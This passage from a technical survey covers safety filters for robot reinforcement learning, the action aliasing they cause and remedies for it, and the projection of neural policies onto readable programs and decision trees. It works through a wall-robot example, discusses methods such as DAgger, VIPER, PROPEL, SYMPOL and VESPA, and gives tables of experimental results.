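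| Proposed velocity | Speed towards the wall (m/s) | Velocity sent | Squared size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.76, 0.18) | 0.6 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| (1.3, 0.9) | 1.5 | (0.7, 0.1) | 1 |

The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so nothing in the data shows that the first proposal was nearly safe and the last was far from it. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

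It matters because many of these algorithms improve a policy using a second network, the *critic*, which is trained to predict the return that follows from an action in a given state. The critic's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the action raises the predicted return fastest. The algorithm adjusts the policy to move its action in that direction.

When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient has to pass through the projection to reach the network. The projection's *Jacobian* describes what happens to it. This is a table of how much each component of the corrected action changes when each component of the proposal changes. For an unsafe proposal in the planar example, the Jacobian is

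I − nnᵀ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

This matrix has rank 1. It preserves a change along the wall, such as (0.8, −0.6), and turns a change along n into zero.

Suppose the best velocity in this state is (0.1, 0.3) and the return falls with the squared distance from that velocity. It is safe because it approaches the wall at only 0.3 m/s. The policy proposes (1, 0.5) and the filter sends (0.7, 0.1). The gradient at the sent velocity points along (−0.6, 0.2), but multiplying it by the Jacobian leaves only (−0.48, 0.36), which is parallel to the wall. Repeated updates move the proposal to (0.52, 0.86) and the sent velocity to (0.22, 0.46). The remaining error is entirely along n, so the Jacobian removes it and learning stops. The robot's velocity stays 0.2 m/s away from the best velocity, although the filter would have allowed the best velocity.

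The problem is worse at corners, where two constraints are met exactly. If the second obstacle from the earlier example also restricts the robot, the filter sends the corner at about (0.43, 0.3). Small changes to the proposal then don't change what the filter sends, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

With the filter in the environment, the algorithm does not use the Jacobian, but the critic has to learn from proposals that all have the same result. A perfect critic would assign the same value to all three proposals in the table, so its gradient along n would be zero and the policy would get stuck in the same place. Real critics are imperfect. A neural network fits a smooth surface to its data, so some slope towards the safe actions can remain. Such errors cannot help the built-in version, because the zero comes from the projection itself,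 so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in that version.

### The two versions have the same optimum

Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable return is the same for both versions. In both, the network proposes an action, the projection corrects it and the robot responds. The versions differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or the environment, which does not affect the robot's behaviour. A network can reproduce any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions, since the projection does not change safe actions.

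The proof assumes that every state has at least one safe action and that the safe actions form a convex set (one without dents or holes), so that the closest safe action is unique. A robot that can pass a post on either side may not satisfy the convexity assumption unless the engineers restrict it to a convex part of its safe actions. The theorem also describes only the optimum, which learning algorithms rarely reach when states and actions are continuous.

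Both versions learn identically in algorithms that combine a *stochastic* policy, which draws each action at random from a distribution, with a critic that rates only states. A2C is one example. Its updates depend on the probability of the proposed action and on the rewards that followed, and neither requires a gradient through the projection. If both versions start from the same parameters and see the same data, they make the same updates throughout. The choice therefore matters mainly for *deterministic* policies, which always give the same action in the same state.

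### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to penalise large corrections. Markgraf and colleagues trace several forms of this penalty. In 2018, Pham and others updated a policy twice at each step, once for the proposed action with a penalty and once for the corrected action. In 2019, Bhatia and others added a term for the size of the constraint violation to the training objective, and in 2021 Bingqing Chen and others used the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. When researchers treat the filter as part of the environment, they more often subtract a penalty from the reward. Markgraf and Althoff reported in 2023 that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than a constant penalty or none, and Bejarano and others confirmed this on real quadrotors in 2025.

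In the 2026 comparison, the reward penalty is a weight w times the squared size of the correction. With w = 1, the three proposals in the table receive penalties of 0.01, 0.25 and 1, so the critic can again assign them different values.

A reward penalty cannot fix the built-in version because the Jacobian still removes the gradient along n, so the penalty has to act directly on the proposed action. The existing method adds the squared correction to the training objective, but this pulls the proposed action only to the boundary of the safe set and ignores later corrections that the action may lead to. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that predicts the total future penalty from the proposed action. In their illustrations, it could bring the policy into the interior of the safe set.

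They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the mean returns for TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies. Higher returns are better, and the modified versions use the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Built in | Built in, distance term | Built in, penalty critic |
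|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the built-in version did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and some of its training runs never converged. Adding a remedy let it catch up, and in statistical tests at least one of the built-in versions with a remedy always did as well as or better than the environment version with a penalty. However, picking the best of four weights somewhat favours the modified versions, and the returns varied a lot between runs.

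The built-in version took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train, because the program has to differentiate the projection at every update. The slowdown was smallest for navigation, where the projection problem is simplest.

The distance term and the penalty critic suit different tasks. In navigation, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, which is where the distance term pushes the policy. On the other three tasks, good actions often lie inside the set, and the penalty critic did better.

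Fewer corrections do not necessarily mean better performance. For the quadrotor with the filter in the environment, a penalty reduced corrections from 194 to 46 per run and improved the return. On the pendulum, the filter rarely intervened even without a penalty. The largest penalty weight removed the last few corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5, so tuning the weight by counting corrections would have led to a bad choice. In navigation, the same weight increased corrections from 84 to 97 per run and also lowered the return.

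The A2C results confirmed the theory, with identical returns for the two unmodified versions on every task. On the pendulum, both versions scored −177 without a remedy, and adding the distance term raised the score to about −7.

### A built-in filter with a soft constraint

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) build a filter into the policy of a simulated four-legged robot. They train a group of networks to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next half second, because falls often begin several steps before it hits the ground. The filter changes the action just enough to keep this prediction from dropping too fast, and a distance term encourages the policy to need fewer corrections.

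The filter makes smaller corrections when the networks disagree. It divides the correction by ‖a‖² + σ²/λ instead of ‖a‖², where a is the constraint's normal vector, σ measures the disagreement and λ is the penalty on relaxing the constraint. In the planar example, where ‖a‖ = 1, σ²/λ = 1 would halve the correction. The Jacobian would then be roughly I − ½·nnᵀ, so half of the gradient along n would pass through. The relaxation therefore reduces aliasing, but it also makes the hard constraint soft, and loosens it most in the states where the predictions are least certain.

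Under random action errors, pushes and uneven ground, this robot completed more runs than one without a filter or one with a learned barrier function. Predicting one second ahead worked less well than predicting half a second ahead, because the longer predictions were harder to learn and made the filter too cautious. Ju and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot.

### What a perfect filter costs

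Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect one does not. Their perfect filter always sends a safe action, and it changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. If the policy learns behind such a filter and keeps it at deployment, three things hold:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the algorithm does.
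- An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, provided that it still explores enough.
- A policy within ε of the best return behind the filter is also within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The last part follows from the equation for the best achievable return V. With the filter φ in place, it reads

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E V(s_next) ]

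where r is the reward, γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible next states. The filter can output every safe action, because it leaves safe actions unchanged, and it never outputs an unsafe one. Taking the maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as taking it over the safe actions only. That gives exactly the equation for the best safe policy without a filter, and the equation has only one solution.

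The proof does not depend on how the filter chooses a replacement, so the result holds for switching filters as well as for projection. It does require the filter to stay the same during training, which excludes a fallback that is updated.

The theorem is compatible with the damage from action aliasing, because it concerns what learning can achieve, and aliasing can keep an algorithm from achieving it. The theorem also doesn't imply that the policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, since a policy that relies on the filter at every step can earn the best possible return as long as the filter stays on.

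### Why real filters do cost something

The premise that fails most often is that the filter uses the largest safe set, since real filters usually use a smaller one. Suppose the wall robot starts from rest, 3 metres from the line, and has to stop at the line as quickly as possible. With the exact safe set, it can accelerate to 2 m/s, start braking 1 metre before the line and arrive after 3 seconds. If the filter relies on a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s², the robot must start braking 1.5 metres before the line and needs about 3.5 seconds. Training cannot recover that half second, because the filter blocks every faster policy.

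A barrier filter can correct safe actions even when it uses the exact safe set. With α = 1, the wall robot's filter starts to reduce full acceleration 4 metres from the wall when the robot is moving at 2 m/s, although one more period of full acceleration would be safe at 1.31 metres. For such a filter, the argument of Oh and colleagues shows only that the policy can become as good as the best policy that the filter never corrects. A filter that misses unsafe states does not limit the return, but it no longer guarantees safety.

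Oh and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. The car had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They could not compute the perfect filter because the observations had 72 and 40 dimensions and the benchmark provides no equations of motion. They instead trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is, and built two filters from them. One relies on the network's estimate. The other, a form of model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and requires the car to stop safely.

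Training with the simulating filter produced no violations in five runs per task. The filter that used the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two methods without a filter: standard training that ends an episode at each violation, and CPO, a well-known constrained algorithm. Both filtered methods achieved returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

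These results show that an imperfect filter need not hurt performance, at least on two tasks with plenty of room. They do not test the theorem directly, because nobody knows the best possible safe return on these tasks. The violation counts also leave out violations during the fallback's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with at most 150,000 for each filtered policy. The simulating filter used the benchmark's own simulator as its model, so its predictions matched what the car then did, but a real robot has no model that exact.

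### Training with a filter and then removing it

Some teams want to leave the filter out at deployment, because a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and a filter may act on wrong position estimates. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier filter during training and adds a reward term that teaches the policy to act safely without it.

The term is the sum of two penalties. One is the amount by which the proposed action violates the barrier condition. The other grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions but never exceeds 1. With the settings from the paper's navigation task, the three proposed actions in the planar example would score −0.14, −1.13 and −1.98 before weighting, so the policy can again learn which one was nearly safe. The filter uses the projection formula for a single constraint, which is fast enough to run for 4,096 simulated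 robots at once.

They tested the combination on a point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The success rates are from 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | With filter at deployment | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy that had never had one, because nothing in its training had discouraged it from proposing unsafe actions. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward term avoided most obstacles by itself, but it still failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts, compared with 10 when the filter stayed on. A policy trained with the reward term alone did almost as well without a filter at deployment, so most of this ability seems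 to come from the term. Training with the filter mainly sped up learning and reduced violations during training. The combination also held up better under random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles when the operator's commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. A policy trained without their method stumbled on the same stairs. They reported no failure rates for these demonstrations. A policy that has learned to avoid obstacles needs fewer corrections, but the safety argument for a filter does not apply when the robot runs without one.

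### Policies that learn by imitation

Many robot arms learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. *Vision-language-action models* are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and engineers usually adapt them to a task by imitation. This training has no reward to subtract a penalty from, and the robot does not try out actions during it, so engineers usually add the filter at deployment.

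The filter's corrections can then push the arm into positions missing from the demonstrations. The camera view in such a position never occurred in the data, so the model's next action may be poor and move the arm even further from the demonstrated positions. Römer and colleagues' filter, PACS, avoids this problem by keeping the arm on its path.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the demonstrations and still lets the filter push the arm aside. Its method, InteR-VLA, uses part of a fixed number of demonstrations to show different ways to do the same task. In the "diverse" version, people record curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle. In the "multimodal" version, an obstacle blocks the direct path, and people record paths over it and around either side.

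Two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, controlled a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Each model learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of the kind being tested. An obstacle always blocked the direct path, and a barrier filter kept the arm's hand away from the obstacle. Each entry in the table shows how often the arm finished the task without a collision over 20 runs.

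| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Multimodal, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The headline improvement, from 0% to 90%, compares the best result with a robot that had no filter and always hit the obstacle. The second row is the fairer baseline for judging the new demonstrations, and the gains over it are still large. With the same training, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of runs without a filter, despite the collisions, but in only 5% when a filter corrected its actions.

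The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded on the sponge task in 60% of runs with multimodal data and 50% with diverse data. The benefit also carried over between tasks. A mixture of multimodal sponge demonstrations and ordinary drawer demonstrations raised π0.5's success on the drawer task from 5% to 65%. Both kinds of data kept their advantage with obstacles of new sizes, types and positions.

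Huang and colleagues give a short proof that adding the new demonstrations brings the training data closer to deployment, provided their states resemble those behind the filter more closely than the states in the ordinary demonstrations do. The proof is correct, but its condition is hard to guarantee because nobody knows which states the filter will produce until the robot runs. The practical advice is to vary the demonstrations in the directions the filter is likely to push.

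The arm still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. When the researchers switched the filter off, the arm avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of runs after diverse training and 65% after multimodal training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The filter prevented every collision in the tests, but 20 runs without a collision in one condition are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

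### Choosing among the options

If a violation is unacceptable, the filter has to stay on the robot no matter how the policy was trained. For a policy that learns by trial and error, the best starting point is to train with the same filter in the environment. This works with any algorithm and any kind of filter, and adds only the time the filter takes to run.

If the return stays low while the filter keeps making large corrections, the next step is to add a penalty proportional to the correction, starting with a small weight. The penalty is worth keeping only if the return improves. If the return barely changes, the filter may be too strict, in which case a larger safe set will help more than further training.

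Building the filter into the policy makes sense when the policy is deterministic, the projection is easy to differentiate and the expected gain justifies training for several times as long. Training should then include a distance term if the best actions lie at the edge of the safe set, or a penalty critic if they lie inside it.

If the policy learns by imitation, the team should record demonstrations of several ways around the places where the filter is likely to intervene. If the team can't retrain the policy, a filter like PACS is the safer choice for the task, as long as the robot can wait safely and the path will clear while it waits.

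## Projecting a neural policy onto one that people can read

A safety filter works without anyone understanding the policy it corrects. Engineers may still want to understand the policy, for example to find out why the filter keeps correcting it or whether the policy has learned the intended task. Policy projection makes this easier by replacing the network with the closest policy in a class that people can read.

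### What counts as readable

The readable policy is usually a short program, a decision tree or a piecewise linear rule, which uses a different linear formula in each region of the state space. There is no agreed measure of readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) starts from *simulatability*, a notion that most researchers accept. It concerns how easily a person can work out the policy's action from the state, and can mean following the policy for a single state or reading through all of it. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes needs only nine comparisons to produce an action, but few people would read the whole tree.

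A much smaller tree is enough for the wall robot:

```
if v ≤ 1:
    if d ≤ 0.5:   a = −2
    else:         a = +1
else:
    if d ≤ 1.5:   a = −2
    else:
        if v ≤ 2: a = +1
        else:     a = 0
```

The tree has four question nodes and five action leaves. A reader can prove by hand that it never drives the robot over the line. Full braking leaves h = d − v²/4 unchanged, so only the three leaves that do not brake can lower it. In each of these, the worst case is the smallest gap and the highest speed. One period later, h is still at least 0.09 for the first of these leaves and 0.19 for the other two. A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 and a speed of at most 2 m/s therefore keeps h ≥ 0 forever.

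The tree loses some performance because it brakes at a gap of 0.5 metres even when the robot is barely moving. A neural network could learn to stop closer to the line, but the proof would be much harder. Like the tree, many networks divide the states into regions with a simple formula in each, but there are usually far too many regions to check one by one.

### Imitation with DAgger

The simplest way to turn a network into a tree is to record the network driving and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This is called *behavioural cloning*, and it has the same weakness as learning from human demonstrations. If the tree brakes late once, it can reach states that are missing from the recordings, and its errors then build up.

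Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the copy errs with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, it can make up to T²·ε mistakes in a run of T steps. With ε = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the states that the copy itself reaches:

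1. Let the network drive, record the states and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree drive and record the states it visits.
3. Look up what the network would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that did best in validation runs.

The early trees can drive badly, so step 2 belongs in a simulator or behind a safety filter.

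Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly u·T·ε, where ε is now the error on the collected data. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be undone, as when a robot can no longer stop before a wall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for behavioural cloning.

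When Kohler and colleagues distilled neural policies into roughly 40,000 smaller ones, including trees, linear rules and small networks, DAgger clearly beat behavioural cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### Distilling a network once: VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, but some matter far more than others. One wrong acceleration hardly affects the wall robot when it is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, but at 1 metre and 2 m/s, any action except full braking leads to a crash.

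VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min over all actions a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return if the teacher keeps control, and Q(s, a) is the return if the robot takes action a once and the teacher then continues. The weight is therefore the return lost by taking the worst action once. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, which concentrates the tree's limited number of questions on states where a mistake would lose a lot of return.

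VIPER produced much smaller decision trees than DAgger. On the video game Pong, with ball and paddle positions as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

Agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of a model's quality. In a more recent example, *ReShap* (2026) fitted simple models to a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the network's return.

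VIPER was meant mainly to make proofs practical. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs to the Pong tree could change before its action changed, which took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network playing the same game, a specialised verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though its answer was less precise.

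Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which it could lose. They located the bad decision, added one node at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds. The original network did not make this mistake, so the distillation had introduced it, but it is not known whether the network makes other mistakes.

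*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that one-off distillation produces a poor policy when the tree approximates the expert network poorly. The wall robot's best braking point follows the curve d = v²/4, but a tree that compares one variable at a time can approximate this curve only with a staircase. The staircase closest to the curve would cross it repeatedly, and wherever it allowed acceleration below the curve, the robot could crash. The nine-node tree avoids this by keeping every step on the safe side, but it copies the best policy less closely as a result.

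### Repeating the projection: PROPEL

To find a good program, an algorithm has to take account of what programs can express while it is still improving the policy. Gradient methods can't do this directly, because adding an "if" to a program is a jump and not a small change. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with PROPEL, which alternates between a network and a program:

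1. Start from a program π, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Add a neural correction c, so that the action in state s is π(s) + λ·c(s), where λ is a small number that limits the correction.
3. Improve c by policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the expected cost. The program stays fixed.
4. Search for the program that best imitates the sum, using DAgger with the sum as the teacher.
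5. Repeat from step 2 with the new program.

Suppose the wall robot's first program brakes at a gap of 1.5 metres whatever its speed v. The network might learn to cancel the braking at low speeds, and the program search could then add this correction to the program as a second condition, on v. The next round starts from this better program, so its correction can fix a different flaw.

Step 4 is the policy projection. In mathematical terms, PROPEL approximates *mirror descent*, which takes a gradient step in a large space and then projects back onto a smaller set. With ordinary squared distance, one round is

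g_t = π_{t−1} − η·∇J(π_{t−1})

π_t = the program π that minimises ‖π − g_t‖²

Here J is the expected cost, ∇J is its gradient, η is the step size and g_t is the improved policy, which does not have to be a program. The second line has the same form as action projection but applies to whole policies instead of single actions.

Verma and colleagues prove a *regret bound*, which compares the programs from T rounds with the best program π* in the class:

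average expected cost of π_1, …, π_T − J(π*) = O(σ·√(1/T + ε) + β)

Here σ measures the random noise in the gradient estimates, β their systematic error, and ε the projection error. More rounds shrink the 1/T term, while the other errors remain but do not build up. If the gradient estimates were exact on average and the projections were perfect, the average cost would approach that of the best program.

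The proof assumes that the cost function and the class of programs are both convex. This means that a policy halfway between two others must cost no more than their average, and that a policy halfway between two programs must also be in the class. The first assumption often fails for robots. Steering left or right around a post may both work, but averaging the two steering commands drives the robot into the post. The second assumption fails for most sets of short programs. Verma and colleagues note that choosing randomly between programs would restore it, but a random mixture is harder to read.

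### The TORCS races

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in the car-racing simulator TORCS, with 25 random seeds per track. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm for training neural policies, and with two methods that distil the DDPG network once: NDPS, which produces programs, and VIPER. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of seeds that ended in a crash. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds crashed.

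| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 / 0% | 323 / 0% | 244 / 0% | 340 / 0% | 403 / 0% |
| DDPG (network) | 79 / 24% | 90 / 28% | 101 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| NDPS (program) | 108 / 24% | 127 / 28% | 163 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| VIPER (tree) | 84 / 24% | 88 / 28% | 111 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
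| PROPEL (program) | 94 / 4% | 119 / 4% | 147 / 12% | 125 / 16% | 257 / 16% |
| PROPEL (tree) | 78 / 4% | 79 / 4% | 110 / 16% | 119 / 24% | 236 / 36% |

PROPEL beat the corresponding distillation method on every track, but its low crash rates depended heavily on its starting point. In the runs above, it started from the hand-written controller, which was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started it from DDPG networks instead, it crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, as often as DDPG did.

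The programs also generalized better to unfamiliar tracks. Of the 20 pairs of different training and test tracks, PROPEL's programs completed a lap in at least half of the runs for 10, its trees for 5 and the DDPG networks for 2.

One of the learned programs controls the accelerator with two standard controllers that differ only in their target engine speed. It uses the higher target when the car is close to the middle of the track and the lower one otherwise, and it reads just two of the 29 available sensors.

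A solver proved in 0.49 seconds that if the last six engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.003 in total, this program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next. This smoothness property rules out some sudden jumps, but it does not imply that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car as well as the program. REVEL, the subject of the next section, builds on PROPEL's loop and adds a verified shield.

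### Training the tree directly

Newer methods can skip the projection by training the readable policy itself. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, do this for decision trees with SYMPOL. A tree normally has no useful gradient, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no decision. SYMPOL uses yes-or-no decisions when the tree acts but treats them as gradual when it computes the gradient, so the tree can learn with standard algorithms. The critic is still a neural network, since only the policy has to be readable.

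The table compares mean returns over 25 test runs. The distilled trees have up to eight levels of questions.

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

Direct training helped most on the last task and on LunarLander, where distillation lost a lot of performance. SYMPOL's trees were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) also optimises whole trees by policy gradient and reports results competitive with imitation.

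The gap between the tree and the network on LunarLander is still large. Marton and colleagues say that trees may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships, because each question in a tree concerns a single variable. This is the same staircase problem, and it affects most robots. Distilled policies have similar trouble. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, small policies almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks but did worse than them on average when controlling simulated robots.

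When a small tree does work, reading it can reveal faults that test scores don't show. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a grid with lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task consistently, but it only had rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their parameters. When they retrained the tree with random positions, it included a rule for recognising the goal and solved the changed grids.

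### Checking a tree by propagating sets: VESPA

A person can't verify how a tree with 50 nodes will behave over hundreds of steps just by reading it. In *VESPA* (2026), König, Marton and colleagues verify trees automatically and use the failures to retrain them. The verifier follows a whole set of states at once instead of simulating individual runs.

The wall robot's tree illustrates one step. Suppose the gap d is between 1.4 and 1.6 metres and the speed is between 1.8 and 2.0 m/s. These ranges form a rectangle, or *box*, of possible states. The question "d ≤ 1.5" cuts the box into two pieces, and the tree assigns a single action to each.

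| Piece | Action (m/s²) | Gap one period later (m) | Speed one period later (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d up to 1.5 | −2 | 1.21 to 1.33 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| d above 1.5 | +1 | 1.295 to 1.415 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The verifier checks whether either new box contains an unsafe state, then splits both boxes along the tree's tests and continues. To limit the number of boxes, it drops any box that lies inside another with the same action.

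The new boxes are slightly too large. The first one includes a gap of 1.21 metres at a speed of 1.6 m/s, which no robot from the original box can reach. If no box touches an unsafe state, the tree is certainly safe in the model for that number of steps, but a box that does touch one may be a false alarm. VESPA can also use *zonotopes*, symmetrical shapes with slanted sides that represent how gap and speed depend on each other, though the tree's questions no longer divide these shapes exactly.

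When a check fails, VESPA traces the unsafe states back to an earlier point in the run, which must be early enough for a different action to help. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the training episodes from that point and half from the normal starting states. A retrained tree replaces the old one only if it passes a comparable or stricter check.

König and colleagues tested this on two small simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright and stay on its track for 200 steps. On average, the verifier could prove the original trees safe for 63.8 steps. Retraining with VESPA raised this to at least 92.7 steps, compared with 85.2 for the same procedure without counterexamples. VESPA needed two rounds to reach what the other version reached in ten.

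No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The mean return also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest it fell because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return was measured over up to 500 steps.

In MountainCar, a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth until it can climb out of a valley. A policy counts as "safe" here if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position, so verification proves that the policy finishes its task, not that it avoids a collision. None of the original trees passed verification. VESPA produced a verified tree in 53 of 60 runs, and in 46 when it did not use counterexamples.

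The CartPole experiments also showed that a policy with high test scores can still fail. König and colleagues selected six trees with near-maximal returns, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof covered only 27 steps. A proof can stop early even when the pole would stay up, because the boxes are too large. Splitting the starting boxes into smaller ones usually extended the proofs. But one VIPER tree did drop the pole or leave the track from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding one of these failures.

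All six trees passed a check of the first 10 steps, which is as far as Bastani and colleagues had verified their CartPole tree in 2018. VESPA checks about nine times as many steps, but it still needs exact equations of motion. The computation it requires also grows with the size of the tree and the number of state variables, which is four for CartPole and twelve for a six-joint arm.

### Can people read the result?

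Policies described as "readable" vary greatly in size. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot achieved a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. A tree that large is too big for a person to read usefully, though a computer can analyse it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) used trees with only two and three leaves in a study with people.

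Short policies can be hard to understand too. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports a one-line program that swings up a pendulum and balances it. The program multiplies the sine of the pendulum's angle by cos(exp(sign(…))). The sign is normally +1 or −1, so this factor is about −0.91 or +0.93. A reader has to work out that the factor only reverses the direction of the push. Further search produced a 121-token program that performed only slightly better and was much harder to understand.

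Researchers rarely test readability on people. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) reported finding no systematic evaluation for programs and proposed a substitute in which one language model describes the program in words, a second tries to rebuild it from the description, and the score is the similarity between the two programs. Kohler and colleagues instead rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure its memory use and how long it takes to compute an action. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also relies on size. These measures are easy to compute and consistent, but they cannot detect when a short formula is confusing.

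*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports the largest user study among these works, with 231 participants. Overall, participants predicted an agent's behavior better from a tree or a program than from a text description, but they preferred using the text. Those with little computing experience also predicted better from the text. A tree may therefore suit the engineer who maintains a robot better than the person who works beside it.

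*ReShap* includes a study in which 50 people traced a tree's decisions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree checks conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and a neural network computes the features from the image. People can follow the comparisons correctly without knowing what feature 13 represents. The inputs to a robot's readable policy should be quantities that engineers recognise, such as gap and speed.

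Predicting a policy's action is also easier than noticing that the action is wrong. A more useful experiment for safety would be to plant a fault in a policy, such as a braking rule that ignores speed, and count how many readers find it.

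## Combining the monitor with policy projection in one learning loop

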